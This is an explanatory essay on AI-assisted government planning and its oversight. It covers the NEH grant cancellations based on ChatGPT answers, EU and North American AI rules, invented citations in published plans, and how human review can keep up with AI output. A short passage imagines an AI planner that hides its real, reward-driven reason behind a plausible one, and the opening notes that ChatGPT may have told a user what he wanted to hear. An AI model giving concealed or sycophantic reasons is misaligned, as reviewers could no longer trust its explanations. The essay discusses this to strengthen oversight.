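Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "not applicable". For each one, he pasted in the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and then explain, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

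ChatGPT's answers were often absurd. It linked DEI to a history of plastics in American cities, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house and the preservation of Boston Pops recordings. It also said that discussions about Chinese American veterans related to DEI, but that a programme for veterans in West Texas did not. Judge Colleen McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons to fit what the user seemed to want. This is plausible, but nobody tested it in the case.

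Fox copied the answers word for word into the spreadsheets that he and Cavanaugh used to prepare the final lists. According to the opinion, they marked 1,057 grants as DEI and cancelled them for that reason. Most of the others were cancelled because the previous administration had awarded them. About 40 grants from that period were kept, including projects on the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

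The plan did have a reviewer of sorts in Michael McDonald, the acting chairperson of NEH. By law, the chairperson has authority over NEH's grants. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He objected to some of them and asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and the cancellation letters went out over McDonald's name, which McMahon called a "fig leaf".

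The government argued that ChatGPT had merely helped bring out the context of the grants. McMahon ruled that ChatGPT's answers were the government's own. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the test that each grant had to pass. DOGE then adopted the answers, and the government could not name a case in which Fox had reviewed a "yes", disagreed and kept the grant. Fox also defended several of the answers when lawyers questioned him. McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented citations in a court filing.

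She found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

- They punished viewpoints and political associations, which violates the First Amendment.
- They used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants, which violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.
- DOGE had no legal authority to make the decision.

The court did not base its ruling on the plaintiffs' claim of arbitrary action, so the ruling doesn't establish how much human review the APA requires. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, concludes that language models are tools and that officials should use them only where they can meaningfully check the work. That is good advice, but checking would not have made this plan lawful. McMahon held that cancelling a grant because it concerned DEI was unlawful, whether or not the grant really did. A careful reviewer of ChatGPT's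 answers would have kept the grant for the plastics history but still cancelled the one for the documentary about a massacre of Black Americans.

The ruling is more useful for showing how courts can judge a plan as a whole. The government wanted the court to examine the grants one by one, but McMahon found a single policy, carried out in a few days through a common process, and let the grant holders challenge it together. An agency that uses one prompt to make a thousand decisions may therefore have to justify that prompt in court.

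To do that, the court had to know that the prompt existed. The government at first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It handed over about 3,700 more, including the records of Fox's ChatGPT use, only after McMahon ordered a fuller search. Reviewers cannot examine a step they don't know about, so agencies that use AI in a plan should keep the instructions and answers with the plan's other records.

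The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that Judge McMahon permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations. She is a trial judge, so other judges don't have to follow her reasoning. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* lists the case as ongoing.

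### What Europe's AI and data laws cover

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a "high-risk" AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act also requires most public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe which groups it could affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must report the result to a supervisory authority. The article doesn't require them to consult the affected people, although the Act's introductory text encourages it where appropriate.

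Both articles depend on what counts as high-risk. The Act's list covers uses such as marking exams, choosing job applicants, assessing claims for benefits and judging asylum applications. Nearly all the listed uses concern individuals. A program that assigns pupils to schools would be on the list, but one that sets the schools' opening times probably would not. The main exception is AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply, where a failure could harm a whole city. But Article 27 exempts that category from the rights assessment.

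Some planning programs may not count as AI under the Act. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude some systems that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation. A routing program like the one Boston used might therefore fall outside the Act. A language model that drafted the same timetable would be an AI system, but probably not a high-risk one.

The EU's "omnibus" law of July 2026 postponed these duties. For the listed high-risk uses, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. Until then, a public body can follow Articles 14 and 27 voluntarily.

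The General Data Protection Regulation already applies, but its Article 22 is narrow. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. If a program assigned a child to a distant school, the family might use Article 22. They would struggle to use it against a new 7:15 school start time, because the timetable is not a decision about them in particular, and a board vote to adopt it would mean the decision was not solely automated.

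### Europe's older rules on plans

The Strategic Environmental Assessment Directive of 2001 requires environmental assessments of certain plans and programmes that public authorities prepare under national or EU law. Those in fields such as transport, energy, water and land use need an assessment if they set the framework for approving later projects such as roads or power stations. Other plans that set such a framework need one only if they are likely to have significant environmental effects.

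The authority must write a report on the plan's likely effects, including those on people and their health. The report must also describe reasonable alternatives and explain why the authority chose to examine those alternatives. Environmental authorities and the public then comment on the report and the draft plan. After adopting the plan, the authority must publish a statement explaining how it took the comments into account and why it preferred this plan to the alternatives. It must also monitor the plan's effects.

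These rules would probably require the estuary's flood planners to publish the option of lower walls for both city and village alongside the program's choice. Villagers could then dispute the forecasts for both options. Optimisation programs can produce good alternatives in hours, which makes this duty easier to meet, but they also make it easier for planners to evade the duty by deliberately choosing poor alternatives.

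Despite its name, the directive can cover general rules. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that Flemish rules on noise and shadow from wind turbines needed an assessment. An AI-written regulation could also fall under the directive. The directive doesn't cover budgets, and it wouldn't cover most school timetables or benefit schemes, because they don't set conditions for building anything.

Article 7 of the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty, covers "plans and programmes relating to the environment". Governments must give the public the necessary information and let it take part while the plans are being prepared. Participation has to start early, "when all options are open", and the authorities must take due account of the result. For an AI-generated plan, this suggests consulting people before setting the objective function. For general policies, governments need only try to offer participation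 where appropriate. The EU and most European countries have joined the convention, but the United States and Canada have not.

National law can protect people affected by other kinds of plan. When a public body in England has to consult, judges expect it to do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give people enough information to respond intelligently, and consider their answers conscientiously. In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court found that a London council had consulted unlawfully on a scheme to cut help with local tax, because it had not told residents about other ways to avoid the cuts, such as raising the tax. The same principle would have applied if a program had drawn up the scheme.

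### Instructions to officials in Washington and Ottawa

Governments also give their own staff rules for using AI. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. According to Public Citizen, it encourages agencies to expand their use of AI, with a focus on "innovation, governance, and public trust". It also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to services.

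For those systems, agencies must test the AI before using it and assess its impact. Someone in the agency who did not develop the AI must review the work. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, seek feedback from users and the public. People affected by an individual decision should have access to human review and an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards in some circumstances.

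This definition could cover a program that plans a national vaccine distribution, so M-25-21 is one of the clearer exceptions to AI policy's usual focus on individuals. But coverage depends on the words "principal basis". If staff edit Gemini's draft of a rail safety rule, the department can say that their judgement, not Gemini's output, was the principal basis for the rule. The memorandum also focuses on reviewing the AI system more than the plan it produces, and the public has no right to enforce the memorandum in court.

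Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and has been revised several times, is stricter but narrower. It applies to systems that make or help make administrative decisions about clients, such as visa applicants or businesses seeking permits. Departments answer a published questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels. From the second level up, outside experts or other qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish at least a summary of their findings. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The questionnaire asks whether the department consulted people outside government, but this is much weaker than a public hearing.

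This directive would not cover Canada's national AI strategy even if a language model had written all of it, because a strategy isn't a decision about a client. If the government turned part of the strategy into regulations, its general rules would usually require it to publish a draft with an analysis of the effects and invite comments. In Canada too, the public's chance to be heard on a plan comes mainly from laws and policies that aren't specific to AI.

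The peer review in Canada's directive would still be worth copying for plans. Neither the APA nor the European directive on environmental assessment requires an independent expert to test the program that produced a plan, and most people who comment on the draft cannot test it themselves. A legislature could require such a review, with a published summary, before consultation on any high-impact plan begins.

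| Rule | What triggers review | Who reviews | Is the public heard? | Who can stop the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Administrative Procedure Act | A federal agency makes or repeals a binding rule, with exceptions | The agency, often OIRA, and courts if someone sues | Yes, in writing | The agency, the White House, Congress or a court |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 27 (from December 2027 for listed uses) | Use of a high-risk AI system | Staff of the body using it, with a supervisory authority informed | Not required | Staff can override or halt the system; authorities can restrict it |
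| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects on a person | A person at the responsible body | Only the person concerned | Nobody, as a rule, since it concerns single decisions |
| EU environmental assessment directive and Aarhus, Article 7 | A plan within their environmental scope | The planning authority, after consulting environmental authorities | Yes, before adoption | The authority, or a court if it broke the rules |
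| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a high-impact decision or action | The agency, including someone who did not develop the system | Where appropriate | The agency |
| Canada's directive | A system helps to decide about a client | The department, with expert review from level two | Not required | The department, for the system only |

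## What happens when a flawed plan has already been published?

Courts and regulators can stop a plan, but someone first has to notice the flaw. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found invented references in several documents that governments had already published. The table compares four of these cases with a housing formula from England, which used genuine data but provoked a political revolt.

| Case | Checks it had passed | Who found the flaw | Time from publication | Response |
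|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy, 2026 | The department's quality assurance, then Cabinet | Journalists | 16 days at most | The minister withdrew it |
| Newfoundland and Labrador's health staffing plan, 2025 | Acceptance by the health department | Journalists | About six months | The consultants promised to correct the citations |
| A report on welfare for the Australian government, 2025 | Acceptance by the government | A researcher | About three months at most | The consultants corrected it and refunded part of the fee |
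| US rules for teen pregnancy grants, 2026 | Approval inside the health department | People suing the department | 22 days | A judge blocked the rules for the time being |
| England's housing formula, 2020 | Approval by the housing ministry for consultation | Councils and members of parliament | Weeks | The ministry returned to an older formula and changed it |

### A draft withdrawn after 16 days

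On 25 March 2026, South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment. The communications department published it on 10 April and gave the public two months to respond. According to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), the draft proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator, along with tax breaks and grants for companies.

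The news outlet News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals in the reference list were fictitious. ITWeb (2026) reports up to six invented references. The law firm DLA Piper says in *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that at least 10% of the academic references were invented. If both figures are right, the list had at most about 60 academic references, and one person could probably have looked them all up in a day or two.

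Cabinet ministers don't usually check references, and they probably assumed the department had. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the withdrawal of the draft AI policy on 26 April. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he says "the most plausible explanation" is that AI generated the citations and nobody verified them. He also promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. By June the department had suspended two officials as a precaution while it investigated.

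Withdrawing the policy caused fairly little disruption because it was still a draft and nobody depended on it yet. The main drawback was the delay. The department planned to take a revised version to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it in January 2027, nine months after the first. It still hoped to finish the policy in the financial year that ends on 31 March 2027. If the public again gets two months to comment, officials will have a few weeks at most to consider the responses.

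The draft had problems besides its fake references. It proposed a fund to compensate people harmed by AI when it was unclear who was liable, but DLA Piper points out that it left open who would pay into the fund and how compensation would be calculated. It also planned a code of conduct for "AI professionals" without defining the term. The withdrawal gives the department a chance to resolve these questions, but the department could also replace six references and publish much the same text.

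### Two reports by Deloitte

In May 2025, the health department of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province short of doctors and nurses, published a 526-page staffing plan. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars. On 22 November, the local news outlet The Independent reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four of the plan's citations were false or appeared to be false.

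The outlet had asked some of the supposed authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, was named as an author of a study on the cost-effectiveness of keeping rural nurses in their jobs. She said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a health researcher, said that a paper credited to her and six others did not exist and that she had worked with only three of them. A third citation linked to an article on a different subject.

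The health department could have discovered the false citations by sending the same emails. Newfoundland had just had a scandal over false sources in its Education Accord, a policy document on schools. That scandal may have led journalists to check the health plan. If so, the false citations might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

In a statement quoted by Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, Deloitte said that it had not used AI to write the plan, only to support "a small number of research citations". It said it was correcting those citations and stood by its recommendations. According to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*, the province asked Deloitte to check its work and said it would take appropriate steps afterwards. This made Deloitte responsible for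 finding the rest of its own errors.

Deloitte's Australian firm had a similar episode a few months earlier. In July 2025 the Australian government published the firm's 237-page report on welfare, which had cost about 290,000 US dollars. A researcher noticed references to academic papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. A corrected version, later posted on the government's website, disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a language model service, but did not specifically blame it for the errors. By October, Deloitte had agreed to refund part of the fee.

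### Do false citations leave the recommendations intact?

Deloitte's defence in both countries was that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. This can be true. For example, one of the false citations in Newfoundland supported the statement that respiratory therapists had felt more stress during the Covid-19 pandemic. Few people would doubt that, and a genuine study could probably replace the false citation.

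The defence is much weaker for the claims about money. Deloitte cited the study that MacLeod disowned to show that financial incentives to stay cost less than recruiting and training new employees. Whether that is true depends on the numbers. Suppose a health service pays each of its 1,000 nurses a bonus of $5,000 a year, and replacing a nurse costs $50,000. The bonuses cost $5 million a year, so they save money only if they prevent more than 100 departures:

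$5,000,000 ÷ $50,000 = 100

If only 80 nurses would otherwise have left, the bonuses lose money even if all 80 stay. The province might still want to pay the bonuses, because an experienced nurse may be worth more than a new one. But it would need a different justification, and someone would have to find the money.

The defence also leaves unclear what the citations were for. If the consultants relied on the studies to reach their recommendations, those recommendations have lost part of their support. If they wrote the recommendations first and used AI to find references afterwards, the invented studies did not influence the advice and removing them does not weaken it, but the plan misled its readers about the evidence behind it.

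To correct the plan properly, a reviewer would first look for genuine evidence for each claim that had a false citation, and delete the claim if there was none. The reviewer would then check whether the recommendations that relied on the claim still made sense. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the other references and figures, since the same staff and procedures produced them. Someone outside the consulting firm should do this work, because the firm has a financial interest in concluding that nothing important has changed.

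### Seven citations in federal court

A court case in the United States raised the question of what remains of a plan without its false sources. Congress has funded programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy since 2010. Three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to testing new ideas. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published notices inviting applications under new rules, which would require applicants to teach abstinence and "body literacy", defined in the notices as understanding how a healthy body functions.

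Three days later HHS cancelled 53 of the 67 existing grants, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). Two counties and two non-profit groups sued in *Hennepin County v. HHS* and asked the court on 15 July to suspend the new policy.

Their evidence included a declaration by Kate Talmor, who had tried to find seven articles cited in the notices. She could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up. The other three had titles similar to those of real articles published in different journals.

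In his 19 August ruling, Judge Christopher Cooper described such references as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). He inferred the use of AI from the kind of error. Unlike in the case over the humanities grants, nobody had produced a record of chatbot use. HHS did not respond to the *Washington Post*'s request for comment, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026).

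In earlier rounds, HHS used an evidence review similar to scientific peer review to identify programmes suitable for repetition. The new notice for proven programmes did not mention that review, and Cooper concluded that HHS had apparently abandoned it. The review might have helped, because experts judging the evidence for body literacy would have had good reason to look for the cited studies.

The false citations take up only a few lines of the 61-page opinion. Cooper found that the policy probably broke the rule against arbitrary action for several other reasons:

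- HHS did not define terms such as "gender ideology" or explain what would count as "normalizing" teenage sexual activity, so applicants had to guess what it prohibited.
- It required abstinence teaching everywhere without dealing with evidence that teaching only abstinence is generally ineffective. Congress had also set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence education.
- It warned of later infertility from birth control without considering a large body of evidence against that claim.
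- It shortened grants from five years to two without explaining why it had dropped its earlier view that short grants gave local programmes too little time.

Cooper would probably have reached the same decision if all seven references had been genuine, so HealthDay's headline overstates their importance by attributing the ruling to fake sources. The fake references did make the body literacy requirement harder to defend, because HHS acknowledged a "near absence" of national standards for teaching it. In Newfoundland, a genuine study could probably have replaced the citation about stressed therapists, but HHS had much less other support for its requirement.

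### What the injunction did not restore

In his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Cooper barred HHS from carrying out the new policy until the case ends, but did not restore the cancelled grants. Some disputes over federal contracts belong in the Court of Federal Claims, and it was unclear whether these grants counted as contracts. One of the non-profit groups had no grant and could probably avoid that obstacle, but it had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. HHS could still invite applications again under the old rules.

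That left programmes without money even though their lawyers had won the main argument. King County in Washington had told the court that its money for a study would run out within two months and that most of three years' work would be wasted. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had already begun layoffs. NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reports that HHS had spent only about $500,000 of the year's $101 million with less than a week to go. One Montana organisation, which taught in 21 counties, had lost its grant and expected to dismiss employees.

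HHS then hired the consulting firm Guidehouse to provide social services for adolescents, for up to $86.1 million. It signed the contract on 30 September, the last day of the financial year. Hennepin County has challenged the award. Its lawyers claim that HHS acted out of public view and with unusual haste (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*). IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Diverting $86M in Teen Pregnancy Prevention Funds* (2026) notes that public records do not establish that the money came from the cancelled grants. Guidehouse says it competed for the work under federal purchasing rules.

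Another judge had already struck down similar requirements in October 2025, partly because HHS had not explained them. Cooper found that HHS had repackaged them in the 2026 notices and added more. Even if a court blocks a document quickly, the agency can write another, and the people who depend on the plan may have to sue again.

### A housing formula with no mistake in its arithmetic

England's housing formula had no false sources to find. In August 2020 the housing ministry proposed a new way to calculate how many homes each council should plan for:

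homes per year = baseline × [1 + (R − 4) ÷ 16 + (R − P) ÷ 4]

R is the typical local house price divided by typical local earnings, and P is the same ratio ten years earlier. The baseline is the expected yearly growth in households or 0.5% of existing homes, whichever is higher.

Take an invented district with 60,000 homes and expected growth of 240 households a year. Its house prices have risen from 9 to 12 times earnings. The baseline is 300, because 0.5% of 60,000 is more than 240. The part in square brackets is

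1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25

so the district has to plan for 675 homes a year. Under the formula in use since 2018, which started from household growth and usually capped the increase at 40%, it would have planned for 336.

Most of the extra homes came from the last term. Each one-point rise in the ratio over ten years added 25% of the baseline, while each point in its current level added only about 6%. Prices had risen fastest compared with earnings in much of southern England, so many rural and suburban districts there faced steep increases in their housing figures. The term reduced the figure where the ratio had fallen, and several large northern cities would have planned for fewer homes.

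Councils and planning consultants worked out the figures for each district within weeks. Many of the MPs who objected were members of the governing Conservative Party who represented the districts with the largest increases. Critics called the formula a "mutant algorithm", a phrase Prime Minister Boris Johnson had used that summer for the program that graded school exams.

On 16 December, about four months after publishing the proposal, the ministry dropped it and kept the 2018 formula, but added 35% to the figures for the 20 largest cities and towns. This brought the national total close to the government's goal of 300,000 homes a year. The 35% was a political choice about where to build. It was the same for London, where homes are very expensive, and Hull, where they are cheap, so it can hardly have measured each city's need.

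Whether the revision improved the plan depends on what the plan was for. The revised formula was less suited than the first to building homes where people could least afford them, but better suited to helping northern cities grow and protecting the countryside, which ministers had also promised to do. The people who might have moved into the extra southern homes mostly lived elsewhere and had little influence over the MPs who objected.

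After another revolt by Conservative MPs, the government made the housing figures advisory in 2023. A Labour government made them compulsory again in December 2024, with a formula that starts from 0.8% of existing homes. Officials could not settle where the homes should go by checking the calculations in these formulas.

### Which remedies repair the plan?

A remedy can repair a plan, help the people it has harmed, or only make the plan look better.

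| Remedy | When it helps | When it mainly improves appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The authority reconsiders the whole plan | It publishes the same plan with new references |
| Correction | Someone rechecks every claim that relied on the error | New references go under the old claims |
| Refund | The client spends the money on an independent check | The plan stays in force unchanged |
| Court order | The agency gathers evidence and decides again | It puts the same policy into a new document |
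| Revision | The new version removes the harm or corrects the goal | It moves the burden to people who complain less |
| Phased introduction | Early results can still change the later stages | The later stages go ahead whatever happens |
| Compensation | Money can make up for the loss | The payment arrives after the service has closed |

Withdrawal is the safest choice when a plan is still a draft, or when the old arrangement still works. Boston could withdraw its school timetable because the schools were still running on the old one. Returning to the old arrangement is much harder once an agency has dismantled it. HHS cancelled the old grants three days after announcing the new ones, so blocking the new policy did not bring back the staff or the programmes.

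Phasing in the new rules would have avoided much of that damage. HHS could have let the existing grants run until 2028, as planned, and applied the rules only to later applicants. The body literacy requirement would still have lacked evidence, but a court could have blocked it before anyone lost a job. England did this in a limited way in December 2020, when it gave councils with nearly finished plans six months to submit them under the old figures.

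Phasing suits some plans better than others. A school district can't easily try new start times at half its schools if the savings depend on every school sharing the same buses. It could instead announce all the changes a year ahead to give parents time to arrange childcare. The extra year would not help a family that could never manage the new hours.

Refunds go to the government that bought the plan and would not directly benefit a nurse or patient in Newfoundland, but they can give consultants a reason to check their work. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of being caught with false citations and would then have to refund $50,000. The expected cost is $5,000, which could be less than the cost of checking every reference in a 526-page document. Checking would be more worthwhile if the contract required a full refund and made the firm list where it used AI. Damage to the firm's reputation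 adds to the incentive, though Newfoundland had already chosen Deloitte to review its nurse staffing before the false citations became known.

Compensation works best for losses with a price, such as a higher childcare bill. In the HHS case, the organisations might eventually recover money, although Cooper noted that courts do not presume a right to damages under agreements like theirs. A payment in 2028 would not replace the data that King County failed to collect in 2026, and it would do little for a teenager who had missed the lessons.

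For a plan with false citations, the best first step is usually to suspend the parts that rely on them while someone independent rechecks the claims. This is less disruptive than withdrawing a whole 526-page staffing plan, and more honest than replacing the references and leaving the plan in force. A plan that is accurate but unpopular, like England's housing formula, needs a public decision about its goal, because rechecking won't settle the dispute.

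### The failures that nobody has found

Outsiders found the flaws in all five cases, but internal checks may catch others, since a false citation that officials catch before publication rarely makes the news. No one counts the plans whose flaws remain undiscovered, either. These cases therefore can't show how often AI-assisted plans contain false evidence or what share of the errors reviewers miss.

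The known cases probably also give a misleading picture of what goes wrong. Invented references may be common among them mainly because they are easy to discover. Anyone can search online for a cited article and email its supposed author to check whether it exists. Showing that a staffing plan underestimates how many nurses will retire, or leaves out a problem in one town, takes far more work.

The evidence that AI caused the errors varies too. Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI in the Australian case and admitted limited use in the Newfoundland one. The minister in South Africa and the judge in the HHS case inferred that AI had been used. False references alone don't prove this, because careless writers produced them long before language models existed. Even where the citations did come from AI, nobody has shown that AI also wrote the recommendations, so none of these documents is a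 proven case of an AI-generated plan.

A government could get a better estimate by choosing published plans at random and checking every reference in them. It would need a fairly large sample. If 3% of all plans contained an invented source, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a clean result would be reasonable evidence that the true share was below about 3%. Auditors could also ask each plan's authors where they had used AI and compare the error rates. An audit of references would still miss a plan whose sources were all genuine but whose goal was wrong. To find those failures, the government would have to go back to the people living under the plan and ask them what had happened.

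## Can human review keep up with faster and more capable planning systems?

Asking people how they live under a plan takes weeks, while planning software can produce new plans in hours. Plans may therefore arrive faster than reviewers can read them. They may also become too complex for people to judge even with plenty of time. Hiring more staff would help with the volume but not with the complexity.

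The first problem for human reviewers will probably be the volume of AI-generated plans. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) warns that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. The warning is about AI companies, which report that AI now writes at least three-quarters of their new code, but reviewers in a planning office could be overwhelmed in the same way.

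### An office that can review 15 plans a week

Take an invented office with ten reviewers, each of whom has 30 useful hours a week. A careful review takes 20 hours, so the office can handle

10 × 30 ÷ 20 = 15 plans a week

Suppose better software raises the number of plans to 60 a week. If the reviewers divide their time equally, each plan gets 5 hours instead of 20. If they keep spending 20 hours on each plan, the queue grows by 45 plans a week. After ten weeks, 450 plans are waiting, and a new one has to wait 30 weeks for review.

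The office could instead sort plans by their stakes and by how hard they would be to reverse.

| Kind of plan | Plans a week | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, hard to reverse | 8 | 20 hours | 160 |
| High stakes, easy to reverse | 12 | 6 hours | 72 |
| Low stakes, hard to reverse | 10 | 4 hours | 40 |
| Low stakes, easy to reverse | 30 | 20 hours for one chosen at random | 20 |
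| Sorting all 60 plans | | 8 minutes | 8 |
| Total | 60 | | 300 |

Reviewing all 60 plans fully would take 1,200 hours. Sorting them cuts the load by three-quarters and protects the most important reviews, but it is only a temporary solution. If the number of plans doubles again and the mix stays the same, reviewing the 16 most serious plans alone would take 320 hours.

Sorting also lets errors through. If three of the 30 minor plans have a serious flaw each week, the random check will take ten weeks on average to pick one. By then about 30 flawed plans will have taken effect, which is tolerable only if they are easy to reverse. Boston's school timetable might have looked reversible, since the district could have changed the hours back a year later, but a parent who had given up a job might not have got it back. An agency could also split one large plan into ten small ones to avoid a full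 review. A public rule based on the number of people affected and the cost of undoing the plan would be harder to evade than the planners' own label.

People who oversee AI seem to start prioritizing which cases to review on their own. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test and found that they could not finish. They then proposed concentrating on tests where the AI was more likely to be wrong or an error would matter more, such as those that received no points or those that students failed by a few points.

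### When reviewers fall behind

Software companies already have large amounts of AI-written work to review. Programmers submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had almost reached that goal. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

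The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became less thorough, as the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. No one had to abolish human review for it to decline, and the company's target didn't reflect the decline because it measured finished changes.

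This was one company with unlimited AI tools, but the pattern appears elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews of the rest. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that a quarter of the developers surveyed used AI to decide which parts of their work deserved attention, but the results don't show that AI review removes the problem of volume.

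Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the reviewers' understanding as well as the work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the team responsible to explain it without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. Team members could pool their knowledge, but together they would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the work was done. They would not have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does internally. If the team failed, the work would stop until it could explain what it had approved.

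A planning office could audit the review of one of its eight most serious plans each week. The audit takes little time, and the chance of facing one gives every reviewer a reason to read the plans. A minister can answer for a flood plan without following the program's search, so Bodkin and colleagues go too far, at least for public plans, in calling approval without comprehension "meaningless" if comprehension includes understanding every calculation.

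### Separate systems to propose, criticise and act

Reviewers could also save time if plans reached them in a better form. In a 2023 essay, Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed what he calls the open agency model. He contrasts it with a single AI agent that forms a plan internally and then carries it out, perhaps without anyone else seeing the plan. An open agency divides the work:

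1. People state a goal, and several different AI models each draft plans for it.
2. Other systems compare and criticise the drafts.
3. People use those criticisms to choose a plan.
4. Further systems carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
5. Independent monitors report on the results, and people revise the plan.

The plans have to be written out in full because the systems that carry them out need to read them. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. In the invented office, that rule would let a reviewer send back a muddled plan after one hour instead of spending 20 on it. Mexico's redistricting already divides the work similarly.

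The most serious objection from readers who discussed the essay is that a written plan need not reveal why a system proposed it. Suppose an AI planner recommends holding a consultation in August and explains that the weather is good for site visits. The real reason may be that its training rewarded plans that met little opposition, and fewer people object in August. One reader argued that engineers would also have to inspect the model's internal activity for signs of deception. A hidden reason matters less in a bus timetable, whose effects reviewers can check, than in a 30-year plan for a region's economy, which they would have to take largely on trust.

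Another reader pointed out that choosing among finished plans gives the planner very little guidance. Picking one plan out of 16 conveys as much information as four yes-or-no answers, because

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

If reviewers instead compare each new draft with the best one so far, and the planner revises after every comparison, reviewers who read 16 drafts give the planner 15 judgments. This is a good reason to let reviewers send plans back with comments as well as choose among them.

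Readers also doubted that a system is safe just because its parts are, since a company of decent people can still do harm. A single agent isn't necessarily secretive either, because its designers can require it to publish its plans and keep to a budget. These objections weaken Drexler's contrast between the two designs more than they weaken his practical advice. Reviewers are still better off with several written plans and critics that did not write them, provided the critics don't all share the planner's blind spots.

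### What AI critics add

AI critics are meant to help human reviewers because finding a flaw may be harder than confirming it. A reviewer might never notice that a timetable doesn't account for an evening clinic, but can check this in minutes once a critic points it out.

Early experiments at OpenAI suggested that AI critics can help people find more errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries of short texts when a model suggested criticisms. The models also seemed to recognise some flaws that they did not describe. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), models caught more planted programming errors than experienced contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each task, but the models also reported errors that did not exist.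 Contractors working with the critic caught about as many errors as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

Later work is less encouraging about simple ways to help reviewers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

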